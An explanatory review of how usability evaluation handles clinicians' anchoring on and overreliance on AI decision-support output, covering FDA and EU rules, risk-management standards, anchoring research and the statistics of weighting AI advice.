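# Usability evaluation of clinicians working with AI decision support, and the risk of anchoring on AI output

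## Clinicians, AI advice and the errors at issue

AI decision support is software in which a machine-learning model produces a suggestion, score or finding about a patient and the clinician makes the decision. Hospitals use it to help read scans, estimate risks and propose diagnoses. Usability evaluation is the study of whether clinicians can use the software safely. Researchers and manufacturers watch people work with it, or measure their decisions, and look for mistakes that its design makes more likely. One such mistake is to stay too close to the software's output when the evidence about the patient supports a different conclusion.

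Older instruments raise this worry less. A laboratory analyser reports a potassium level and the doctor works out what it means. AI systems also supply the interpretation, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and it goes straight into the doctor's own thinking. Sánchez concludes that evaluations should test the clinician and the system working together, usually called the human-AI team. A model can be very accurate alone and still add little when a doctor uses it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also uses the term "human-AI team" in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. For tools that assist a clinician, it suggests asking whether the user does at least as well with the device as without it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, describe a more ambitious ideal, complementarity,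 in which the team does better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. This is the best official figure for the spread of the technology, but it is a poor measure of use because the list records authorisations, not clinical adoption, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company's announcement of a study of the list, points out. The list also omits some decision support software, which Congress excluded from the legal definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. No listed device uses generative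 AI, so the count does not include chatbots that doctors consult between patients. Authorisation also does not show that patients fare better. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, researchers reviewed 1,357 cleared devices and found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

### What the human in the loop does

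People often describe these systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning a person stands between the model's output and the patient. The phrase covers a wide range of arrangements. The FDA describes a continuum from fairly autonomous systems to aids whose output a human interprets before making the clinical decision. Some systems that screen for diabetic eye disease work without a specialist rereading the images, and those fall outside decision support. Even among the aids, what the human can contribute depends a good deal on the form of the advice.

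Radiologists report mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 2 means a benign finding, 3 means probably benign (usually with a repeat examination in about six months), 4 means suspicious and normally leads to a biopsy, and 5 means that cancer is very likely. Software can suggest a category, and the radiologist can check it by looking at the same image the software processed. Most people have this kind of case in mind when they say that a human will catch the errors.

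A numerical risk score is hard to check. In November 2026, according to RTTNews' *FDA Clears AI Tool That Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Before Diagnosis* (2026), the FDA cleared Mammo Risk, which uses a routine 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within the next three, four or five years. A doctor who sees a score of 3% cannot tell by eye that it should have been 6%, and will find out years later, if at all. The doctor can still decide what to do about the score, such as ordering extra imaging, and consider information the software did not have, such as family history. Some numbers are easier to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with the help of an AI estimate, which a pathologist could in principle check by counting the cells.

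With a language model, the doctor typically types in a summary of the case and gets back a list of possible diagnoses, often with reasons. A symptom she leaves out of the summary cannot affect the list. She also rarely accepts or rejects the whole list. She may take the fourth item seriously, ignore the rest and order a blood test. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that much research misses this by treating reliance as a yes-or-no matter. They add that a wrong suggestion can still do some good if it prompts a test or an early follow-up. That seems right, but partial reliance also makes errors harder to trace, since nobody can say afterwards exactly where the list influenced the decision.

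### Usability, and how people test it

Making the buttons easy to find is the smaller part of usability for AI decision support. In its draft guidance, the FDA includes under usability whether users can "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finalising the text a priority for the coming year. In the mammogram example, software whose controls work perfectly can still fail at any of several steps. The radiologist has to notice the suggested category, know which breast it refers to, understand that it is a model's estimate from certain images rather than a colleague's report, and give it appropriate weight in her decision.

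The FDA's reason for particular care with AI is that users may be unable to verify its output easily and independently. They can follow a simple decision tree from start to finish, but may never fully understand why a deep neural network produced a given recommendation, however much documentation they have. The agency expects this to be a bigger problem when users have little training in interpreting model output, when they must act urgently, and when updates change the model.

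A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) limits the term to results that did or could cause harm and were not caused solely by device failure. Suppose the software classifies a cancer as benign and the radiologist signs the report. The software failed, but the patient was harmed only because the radiologist accepted its output, and the guidance allows for hazards that arise from device failure and use together. On that reading, accepting an AI mistake is also a use error, at least where the manufacturer expected the radiologist to read the image herself. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrong, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, and it counts compromised medical care as harm.

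Formative evaluation takes place while the design can still change. Developers watch users try a sketch, a prototype or an early working version to see what works and where someone could go wrong, then fix the problems and test again. For example, some radiologists testing an early screen might read the figure "2", which stands for a benign finding, as a two per cent risk of cancer. The designers could act on that without statistics, by writing "benign finding" beside the number and testing the screen with more radiologists. The FDA notes that many use errors cannot be anticipated until someone observes simulated use of the device, which is the main argument for starting early.

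Summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, tests whether the intended users can use the finished product safely. Testers look for use errors that could cause serious harm and check whether warnings, training and other measures against known risks work. This is separate from performance validation, in which the manufacturer shows that the device meets its specifications, for example that the model's categories are accurate enough, since a product can pass performance validation and still mislead its users.

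### Anchoring and automation bias

A radiologist opens a mammogram and, before looking at the image, sees that the software has put it in category 2, benign. The software is wrong, because there is a small irregular mass in the breast. Without the software, she would have found the mass and chosen category 4.

She may rely on the category instead of her own reading. She glances at the image, notices nothing suspicious, agrees with the 2 and moves on. This is automation bias, which means following automated output in place of one's own checking. Her mistake is a commission error because she acted on wrong output. Automation bias can also produce an omission error, in which the user misses something because the system did not flag it. If the software were designed to circle suspicious spots and had circled nothing, she might have missed the mass.

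Or she may read the image carefully and find the mass, but still misjudge it. Starting from the software's rating of 2, she decides that the edges look fairly smooth and settles on 3, which means probably benign, with a follow-up in six months. The patient needed a biopsy. This error is called anchoring, in which a judgement ends up closer to a value or suggestion seen earlier than the evidence warrants. She made it even though she checked the image and disagreed with the software.

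The distinction matters for testing because a study that measures how often clinicians agree with wrong advice will count the radiologist who glanced but miss the one who settled on 3. It probably matters for remedies too, since a reminder to look carefully at every image is meant to prevent glancing and may do little for someone who was already looking. The two errors can't always be separated in practice. If the radiologist reports a 2, an outsider cannot tell whether they skipped the reading or did it and then moved all the way to the software's answer.

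Researchers distinguish anchoring from automation bias in different ways. Rosbach and colleagues follow earlier work in treating anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but they measure the two separately. They count the cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement as automation bias, and they measure anchoring by estimating how much weight the AI's number carried in the final answer. Sánchez lists anchoring among the characteristic errors of doctors reasoning without a machine, and automation bias among the harms of relying on one, but also blurs the distinction by describing poor reliance as a state in which the AI output anchors judgement. Definitions of a commission error vary too. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines it as following incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts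 it, while Rosbach and colleagues require only that the user adopt the wrong output without critical evaluation. A radiologist who accepts wrong advice after barely looking at the image fits the definition of Rosbach and colleagues better than van Zyl's. Most of this is disagreement over labels, so the behaviour a study measured matters more than the term it uses.

### Relying too much and too little

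Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. Automation bias leads directly to overreliance. Anchoring does so only when the clinician ends up adopting the AI's answer, so the radiologist who settled on 3 had, strictly speaking, rejected the advice. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting AI advice that is right. Suppose the software had correctly put the mass in category 4, and the radiologist, tired of its false alarms, had overruled it and written 2. The patient would have been just as badly off. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Any evaluation has to look at both failures, because telling staff to ignore the software would eliminate overreliance but also lead them to disregard correct advice.

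To rely on AI advice appropriately, a clinician has to spot the cases in which it is wrong, but the better she thinks the system is, the less reason she sees to look for them. A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists using standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose, for illustration, that software wrongly calls one in ten such cancers benign. It would then make this error about once in 2,000 mammograms. A radiologist who carefully rechecks every benign classification will almost always find that the software was right, after spending minutes she does not have. If she misses the one error, she may not find out for a year or more, when the woman comes back with a lump, quite possibly to another hospital.

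It would be unfair to call this carelessness, because attention is limited and it is sensible to focus it where errors seem more likely. But the hospital keeps a human reader partly to catch the rare failure, and she learns from working with the software that there is hardly anything to catch. Her trust also rests on the system's reputation and on the common cases, which may not resemble the case in front of her. The FDA warns that acceptable overall performance can mask worse performance in particular groups of patients. It also warns that users may be less likely to notice when a device's performance changes after release, for instance where the process is highly automated and people have little involvement.

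This rarity also makes the problem hard to detect in a test. If false reassurance occurs in one mammogram in 2,000, a study in which radiologists read 200 ordinary screening mammograms has about a 90% chance of including no such case.

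## What regulators and standards ask for

The usual method of usability engineering comes from IEC 62366-1, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2015 and amended in 2020. The manufacturer works out in advance how patients could be harmed by the way people use a product, then builds its tests around the worst cases. A manufacturer of mammogram software, for example, can test what radiologists do when the software wrongly reassures them, without waiting for the one scan in 2,000 on which this happens. Following the standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it and European assessors generally expect it.

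### From the use specification to the final test

The manufacturer starts with a use specification, which records who will use the product, on which patients, where and how. Some seemingly minor details matter a lot. For example, a radiologist's task changes depending on whether she sees the software's category before or after she opens the image. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists similar information, including how much of the work the device automates compared with current care.

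The manufacturer then carries out a use-related risk analysis. This identifies the interface features that bear on safety, the use errors people could make with them, and the sequences of events that could end in harm ("hazard-related use scenarios" in the standard). In one such scenario, the software shows category 2 for a mass that needs a biopsy, and the radiologist glances at the image and agrees. The manufacturer needs a separate scenario for the case in which she finds the mass but settles on category 3.

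A manufacturer could use two definitions in the standard to leave these scenarios out. A malfunction that causes an unexpected result is not a use error, so the manufacturer might treat a wrong category only as a problem of model accuracy, although accepting that category is still a user's action, as it is under the FDA's guidance. The standard also excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate misuse that no reasonable change to the interface could control. A hurried glance at an image that the software has already labelled benign hardly qualifies, since the manufacturer could withhold the label until the radiologist has recorded her own reading.

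The manufacturer can then include all of the scenarios in the final test or select them by the severity of the possible harm. Rarity is not a reason to leave one out, which helps when testing AI decision support, because false reassurance about a cancer is rare but severe.

The user interface specification turns the analysis into testable requirements, such as "The screen shows the words 'benign finding' beside the figure 2", rather than general ones like "Radiologists should exercise judgement". Formative evaluation follows, and then summative evaluation. Dangerous errors by participants in the summative evaluation do not automatically fail the product, but the manufacturer has to find their causes and decide whether a better interface is necessary and practicable. If it decides against further changes, it assesses the risk that remains.

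### How a use error becomes a risk

That last assessment takes place under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The radiologist's behaviour affects the probability. In the earlier illustration, the software wrongly calls a cancer benign once in 2,000 mammograms. If radiologists follow half of those errors, a cancer is missed this way once in 4,000 mammograms. If they follow one in ten, it happens once in 20,000. A manufacturer that assumes radiologists will catch nine in ten errors rather than half will therefore estimate one-fifth the risk for the same software. A usability study is one of the few ways to check that assumption.

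ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. The manufacturer should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then use warnings and training. An on-screen reminder to doctors that AI can make mistakes belongs in the last group.

ISO/TS 24971-2 gives separate guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The FDA points manufacturers to an American counterpart, AAMI CR34971, because it says AI devices can carry risks that are new or different from those of other software. The agency is particularly concerned about risks from information that users lack or misunderstand. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that a model performs worse on one subtype of a disease has no reason to be more careful when using it for that subtype.

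### The FDA's trigger, and what lies below it

In the United States, how much human factors evidence a manufacturer needs depends largely on whether the device has a critical task, which the manufacturer determines by analysing all the tasks. If there is one, the FDA's 2016 human factors guidance calls for a validation test, normally in simulated use with at least 15 people from each user group. Interpreting a suggested mammogram category is clearly critical, since a mistake can delay treatment for cancer.

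Suppose software estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and the worst plausible result of misreading the estimate is an unnecessary appointment. The manufacturer may find no critical task. The FDA says in Appendix D of its draft on AI devices that such a manufacturer may not need to submit a validation report, but may still have to document and address any risk from misuse, including misinterpretation, and not just the risk of serious harm.

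This matters most when the manufacturer relies on information to reduce a risk. For example, it might argue that doctors will not trust the bone-age estimate too much because the screen shows a margin of error. If it supports that argument with a usability test, the FDA wants it to fix the protocol and analysis plan beforehand and justify the method. The test should show that users can both find the information and apply it, because a doctor who can point to the margin of error may still treat the estimate as exact when she decides about the child.

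The FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study for complex devices, recording how users interpreted the AI output and what they then did. Such a study could detect anchoring if someone compares the doctors' decisions with what the evidence warranted, but a questionnaire asking whether they understood the screen would not.

Appendix D is not binding and would not become so if finalized, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. The regulation on quality systems does require manufacturers to validate a design against users' needs. The text was still a draft in October 2026, but it had moved up to the FDA's top priorities for the coming year. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it on the B-list, the agency's second tier, along with a separate guidance on the human factors information that belongs in a marketing submission. Taylor reported that the new list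 of top priorities also includes a plan to draft advice on generative AI.

### Where automation bias went in January 2026

Some decision support escapes all of this because it is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
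3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, and the agency issued a corrected text on 29 January.

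Law firms gave their clients different accounts of what the FDA did with its discussion of automation bias. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the FDA removed it, which widened the ways clinicians could use software without the software becoming a device. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA had moved it from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* gives the same account as Gonzalez and Newberger.

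Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the 29 January text, shows that the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from Criterion 3 to the end of Criterion 4. The FDA warns that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. The agency therefore looks at how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it decides whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. Sheppard Mullin was right that the passage had gone from Criterion 3, but wrong that the FDA had retreated from these factors.

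The move probably changes few outcomes, since software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. Gonzalez and Newberger make this point, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) likewise finds the approach to urgent decisions unchanged. Covington also notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The 29 January correction deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, apparently one left under Criterion 3 that the National Law Review had flagged as a possible oversight, but several of the guidance's examples still describe software for urgent decisions as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

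The new position makes more sense, because Criterion 4 concerns whether a doctor is able to check the advice, and automation bias affects whether she does. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The first objection is a fair criticism of how the FDA researched the issue. The second seems weaker, since being used to urgent decisions does not give doctors time to check the software.

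### Which software escapes

Software that reads mammograms is a device however well it explains its output, because it analyses an image. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device, even if it uses only the patient's records. Two of the FDA's examples in the Innolitics transcript are closer to the boundary. One program uses family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (a gene in which some variants raise the risk of breast cancer) to recommend that the doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. It can avoid being classed as a device if it also meets Criterion 4. The other uses information from the medical record, including the latest mammography report, to list follow-up options. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor cannot tell what information it used or which variables drove the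 result, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and its users have time to think.

The FDA also changed its treatment of software that gives a single answer, which probably matters more for anchoring than the relocated passage. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, in 2022 the agency considered software a device if it gave one specific output or a risk score for a specific disease. It now intends not to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. An example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

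A doctor given a single diagnosis rather than a list of options has to think of the alternatives herself. The FDA's safeguard is that the alternatives must be clinically inappropriate or, in its example of a diagnostic program, "highly improbable". But the developer judges this first, and the National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it would assess that judgement. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally welcome lighter regulation of low-risk software, worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients unless they are properly validated.

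Usability still matters for software that escapes review. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to tell whether their software meets Criterion 4, and it recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the doctor. But a developer whose software is not a device makes no marketing submission, so the FDA would not ordinarily see the test. Criterion 4 also concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a program that displays its sources clearly could meet it even if doctors never open them.

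The FDA may regulate medical devices that use generative AI under a different scheme, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency would judge risk by how independently the device acts and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Testing would resemble clinician credentialing, with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make it more important to notice when doctors follow wrong output in ordinary work, where no one has planted the errors and the right answer may not be known until later.

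### Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most decision support that counts as a medical device. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The provider must also enable them to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. Under Article 26, hospitals and other organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

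This is a duty to make it possible for clinicians to be aware of automation bias, which is weaker than a duty to show that they rely on the AI appropriately. A manufacturer might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training. The radiologist who settled on category 3 could have read that paragraph, understood automation bias and still anchored on the AI's output.

As adopted, the Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, makers of such devices do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

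The EU Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use error caused by the device's ergonomic features or the environment of use, and to take into account the knowledge, experience and training of the intended users. The Regulation does not mention automation bias, but the duty to reduce use error seems to cover a display that encourages radiologists to skip the image. Some older devices that meet certain conditions can stay on the market under earlier certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

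### Testing the team and reporting the results

The idea of testing the clinician and the software together comes from principles for good machine learning practice that the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published in 2021. The seventh principle calls for a focus on the human-AI team when a model has a human in the loop. The FDA applies it in its draft guidance on AI devices by matching the study to the device's role. A study of a fairly autonomous system may mainly measure the model's own accuracy, while the manufacturer of an aid to radiologists may need a reader study, which compares how well radiologists interpret images with and without the software.

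DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from early clinical studies of AI decision support, including how far users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, the results of any usability evaluation, and how users' performance changed with experience. This information is more useful for detecting overreliance than accuracy alone, but a high rate of agreement means little unless researchers separate the cases in which the system was right from those in which it was wrong. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems, companies and universities, treats usefulness, usability and efficacy as one principle in its testing guidance. Neither the guideline nor the Coalition's guidance is legally binding.

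### No pass mark

IEC 62366-1 sets no limit on how many participants in a summative test may accept wrong AI output, and neither do Appendix D, the guidance on clinical decision support or Article 14. ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk. If the software showed each of 15 radiologists a cancer wrongly labelled benign and six accepted the label, one company could decide to redesign the screen while another dismissed the errors as the result of a difficult case, and both might satisfy their assessors.

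There is a decent argument against a universal limit. If radiologists working alone would have missed the same cancer six times out of 15, the software has not obviously done harm. A sensible limit would have to account for how hard the case is without AI, and an accepted way to do that would be more useful than a single percentage.

Comparing clinicians' performance with and without the software can show whether it helps overall, but can hide the errors it causes. If radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers alone and 85 with the software, it may have helped them find ten they would have missed and led them to miss five they would have found. A manufacturer that reports only the two totals answers the FDA's question about whether users do at least as well with the device, but does not disclose the five cancers missed because of the software.

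## Why an AI suggestion moves judgement, and when that is an error

When software leads radiologists to find some cancers and miss others, it does both by moving their judgement. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1970s, mostly with numbers that carried no useful information. An AI suggestion is usually informative, so nobody can call a clinician's shift towards it an error without knowing how large a shift the evidence warranted.

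### Two explanations of anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10, and 45 among people who saw a 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 40,320, gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512.

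Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the first number they see and adjust too little. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps that later psychologists spelled out. A person checks whether the starting value is plausible and, if it isn't, keeps adjusting it until it seems plausible. Suppose a pathologist looking at a tissue image would accept any tumour cell percentage between 40 and 60. She would adjust an AI estimate of 20 upwards and stop near 40, or adjust an estimate of 80 downwards and stop near 60.

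Strack and Mussweiler proposed a rival account, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). They proposed that considering a number brings to mind evidence that fits it, which people then use in their own estimate. The pathologist who considers 20% thinks of the stretches of tissue with few tumour cells, and she still has these in mind when she makes her estimate.

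Neither account has held up well. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Harris and colleagues failed in 2019 to replicate a key result of selective accessibility. Röseler and colleagues consider that account falsified. They then tested the adjustment account, which implies that people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Four preregistered experiments with 898 participants showed no such effect. At least one was a weak test, though, because people given a time limit in an online quiz about river lengths took roughly half as long but reported feeling no more hurried than people without one.

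In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue from eye-tracking data that both processes operate. Students who saw an anchor spent roughly a fifth less time looking at the relevant parts of the screen. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a search for evidence that fits the anchor, but the students may just have looked less carefully.

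The effect itself is better established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts its average size at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The effect was weaker or absent where the anchor was a random number or people had incentives to be accurate. It is hard to know what this implies for AI, because a radiologist has strong reasons to be accurate but also has better reasons to heed a medical device than a random number. Results from quiz questions are probably a poor guide to the effect's size in a reading room.

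### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis one already has, and to give that evidence too much weight. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that researchers often fail to separate it from anchoring. In an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, a patient's suggestion of a serious diagnosis influenced doctors' diagnoses. Martínez and Martínez accept this result but question whether it shows anchoring. An anchor can be meaningless, whereas a suggested diagnosis gives the doctor a hypothesis to pursue. She may order tests that could support it and skip those that could rule it out. The experimenters did not record what the doctors suspected beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the suggestion shifted their starting point or led them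 to search one-sidedly for evidence.

Most AI suggestions are more like the patient's diagnosis than the wheel of fortune, because "category 2" is a hypothesis about the breast. A radiologist who sees every feature of the mass correctly but moves her rating towards 2 has anchored. If she reads a blurred edge as smooth because she expects a benign mass, she is showing confirmation bias. The radiologist who settled on category 3 in the earlier example probably did some of both.

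The distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias is less clear than Martínez and Martínez suggest, because it works best if anchoring is insufficient adjustment. If an anchor works by bringing agreeing evidence to mind, as Strack and Mussweiler thought, the two are hard to tell apart. The distinction still matters in practice, because a forced delay before the final decision might help a clinician who gave the suggestion too much weight, but one who searched badly because of it probably needs a reason to look for contrary evidence.

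### How far a clinician should move

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and the AI's estimate is 60%. If the AI is usually about right, she should give its estimate some weight, and revising her answer to 50% would not show that she was biased.

Statisticians have worked out how far she should move under some simple assumptions. In 1969 Bates and Granger found the weights that minimise the error when someone combines two forecasts, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. Let *w* be the weight on the AI, so that the final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the clinician's estimate plus *w* times the AI's. Let *C* and *A* be the standard deviations of the clinician's and the AI's errors. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

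(1 − *w*)²*C*² + *w*²*A*²

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − *w*)*C*² + 2*wA*², equals zero, which gives

*w* = *C*² / (*C*² + *A*²)

The best weight on the AI is therefore the clinician's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the pathologist's error is 15 percentage points and the AI's is 10, the best weight is 225/325, or 0.69. If the AI's error is 20 points instead, the best weight falls to 225/625, or 0.36.

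| | AI error of 10 points | AI error of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the AI | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Best final answer, given estimates of 40% and 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Combined error at the best weight | 8.3 points | 12.0 points |
| Combined error at a weight of 0.5 | 9.0 points | 12.5 points |

Suppose researchers find that pathologists move halfway towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5. That is too little with the better AI and too much with the worse one, so researchers cannot tell from the weight alone whether the pathologists anchored. In both cases, moving halfway adds fairly little error compared with the best weight, and the pathologist's error is still smaller than the 15 points she would have alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 0.5 is generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, and research in which people moved only about 0.3 of the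 way on average. The rule fits best when the person and the adviser are about equally accurate.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) sets out the conditions the formula needs in the general case, and each can fail in a hospital. The estimates have to be unbiased, so if the AI overestimates by 10 points on slides from a particular scanner, the pathologist should subtract those 10 points before averaging. The formula also minimises squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

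Independence is the most doubtful condition, since a confusing patch of tissue can mislead both the pathologist and the AI. If their errors correlate at *r*, the best weight on the AI becomes (*C*² − *rCA*) / (*C*² + *A*² − 2*rCA*). With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the better AI rises from 0.69 to 0.86. The combined error is then 9.8 points, compared with 10 for the AI alone, so the pathologist adds almost nothing. With the worse AI, the best weight falls from 0.36 to 0.23.

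A clinician rarely knows any of these figures. Forecasters have the same problem, and *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that supposedly optimal weights often do worse than a simple average because people have to estimate them from limited data. Moving halfway may therefore be a sensible default for a pathologist who has no good reason to think that she or the AI is more accurate. Researchers who want to call this a bias need to measure both the pathologist's error and the AI's, preferably on the same cases.

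### A positive result and a rare disease

Many AI systems give a yes or no instead of a number. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that the AI has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of patients with the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those without it). Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 90 of the 900 who do not. Half of the flagged patients have the disease, so a doctor with no other information should raise her estimate for a flagged patient from 10% to 50%, and doing so is not anchoring.

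If she raises it to 90%, she has raised it too far, perhaps by confusing the AI's sensitivity with the probability that the patient is ill. Psychologists use the term base-rate neglect for giving too little weight to how common a disease is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast screening with 1% prevalence, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, where only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Physicians often get this wrong too. Martínez and Martínez suggest showing clinicians the base rate as a deliberate, helpful anchor. This seems sensible, but the source they cite is a *Psychology Today* article.

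### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the doctor now reads the scan herself, also with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and finds signs of the disease. If her errors are independent of the AI's, each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 1 to 1 after the AI's result and reach 9 to 1 after her own, which is a probability of 90%.

That is right only if her reading is independent of the AI's. If she saw the AI's answer first and it led her to see a faint shadow as a lesion, her reading partly repeats the AI's, though she thinks of it as a second opinion. In the extreme case, where she would have agreed whatever the scan showed, the probability is still 50%.

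*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related mistake in an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent, and they gave the predictions too little weight. A radiologist and an AI that use the same image can share errors without influencing each other, so this does not show that the AI changed what the radiologists saw. But radiologists who do not allow for shared errors of this kind seem unlikely to allow for errors that the AI caused them to share.

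*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for comparing these mistakes. A rational person multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the case evidence and by the strength of the AI's output. The model raises each of these three factors to an exponent, which equals 1 when the person gives that factor the correct weight. Anchoring is an exponent above 1 on the AI's output, and confirmation bias is an exponent above 1 on the prior odds.

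If the doctor who has only a positive AI result gives the AI's output an exponent of 2, she multiplies the odds by 81 instead of 9 and arrives at 90%, as if she had counted the AI's output twice. She would also arrive at 90% if she ignored the prevalence, which is an exponent of 0 on the prior, so we cannot tell from her answer alone which mistake she made. The model also assumes that she perceives the scan and the AI's output independently, so it cannot directly represent a suggestion that changes how she reads the scan.

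### Why a system can seem better than it is

These calculations depend on how accurate the AI is, and a clinician often has only an impression of that. If the pathologist believes that the AI's error is 10 points when it is really 20, she gives the AI a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.36. Her combined error is then 14.6 points, hardly better than working alone.

Positive first impressions of an AI can increase overreliance, according to work by Nourani and colleagues that von Felten and colleagues cite. A good start is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that is right 80% of the time will get its first ten cases right about one time in nine. A perfect start is even more likely if a hospital introduces the system with easy cases.

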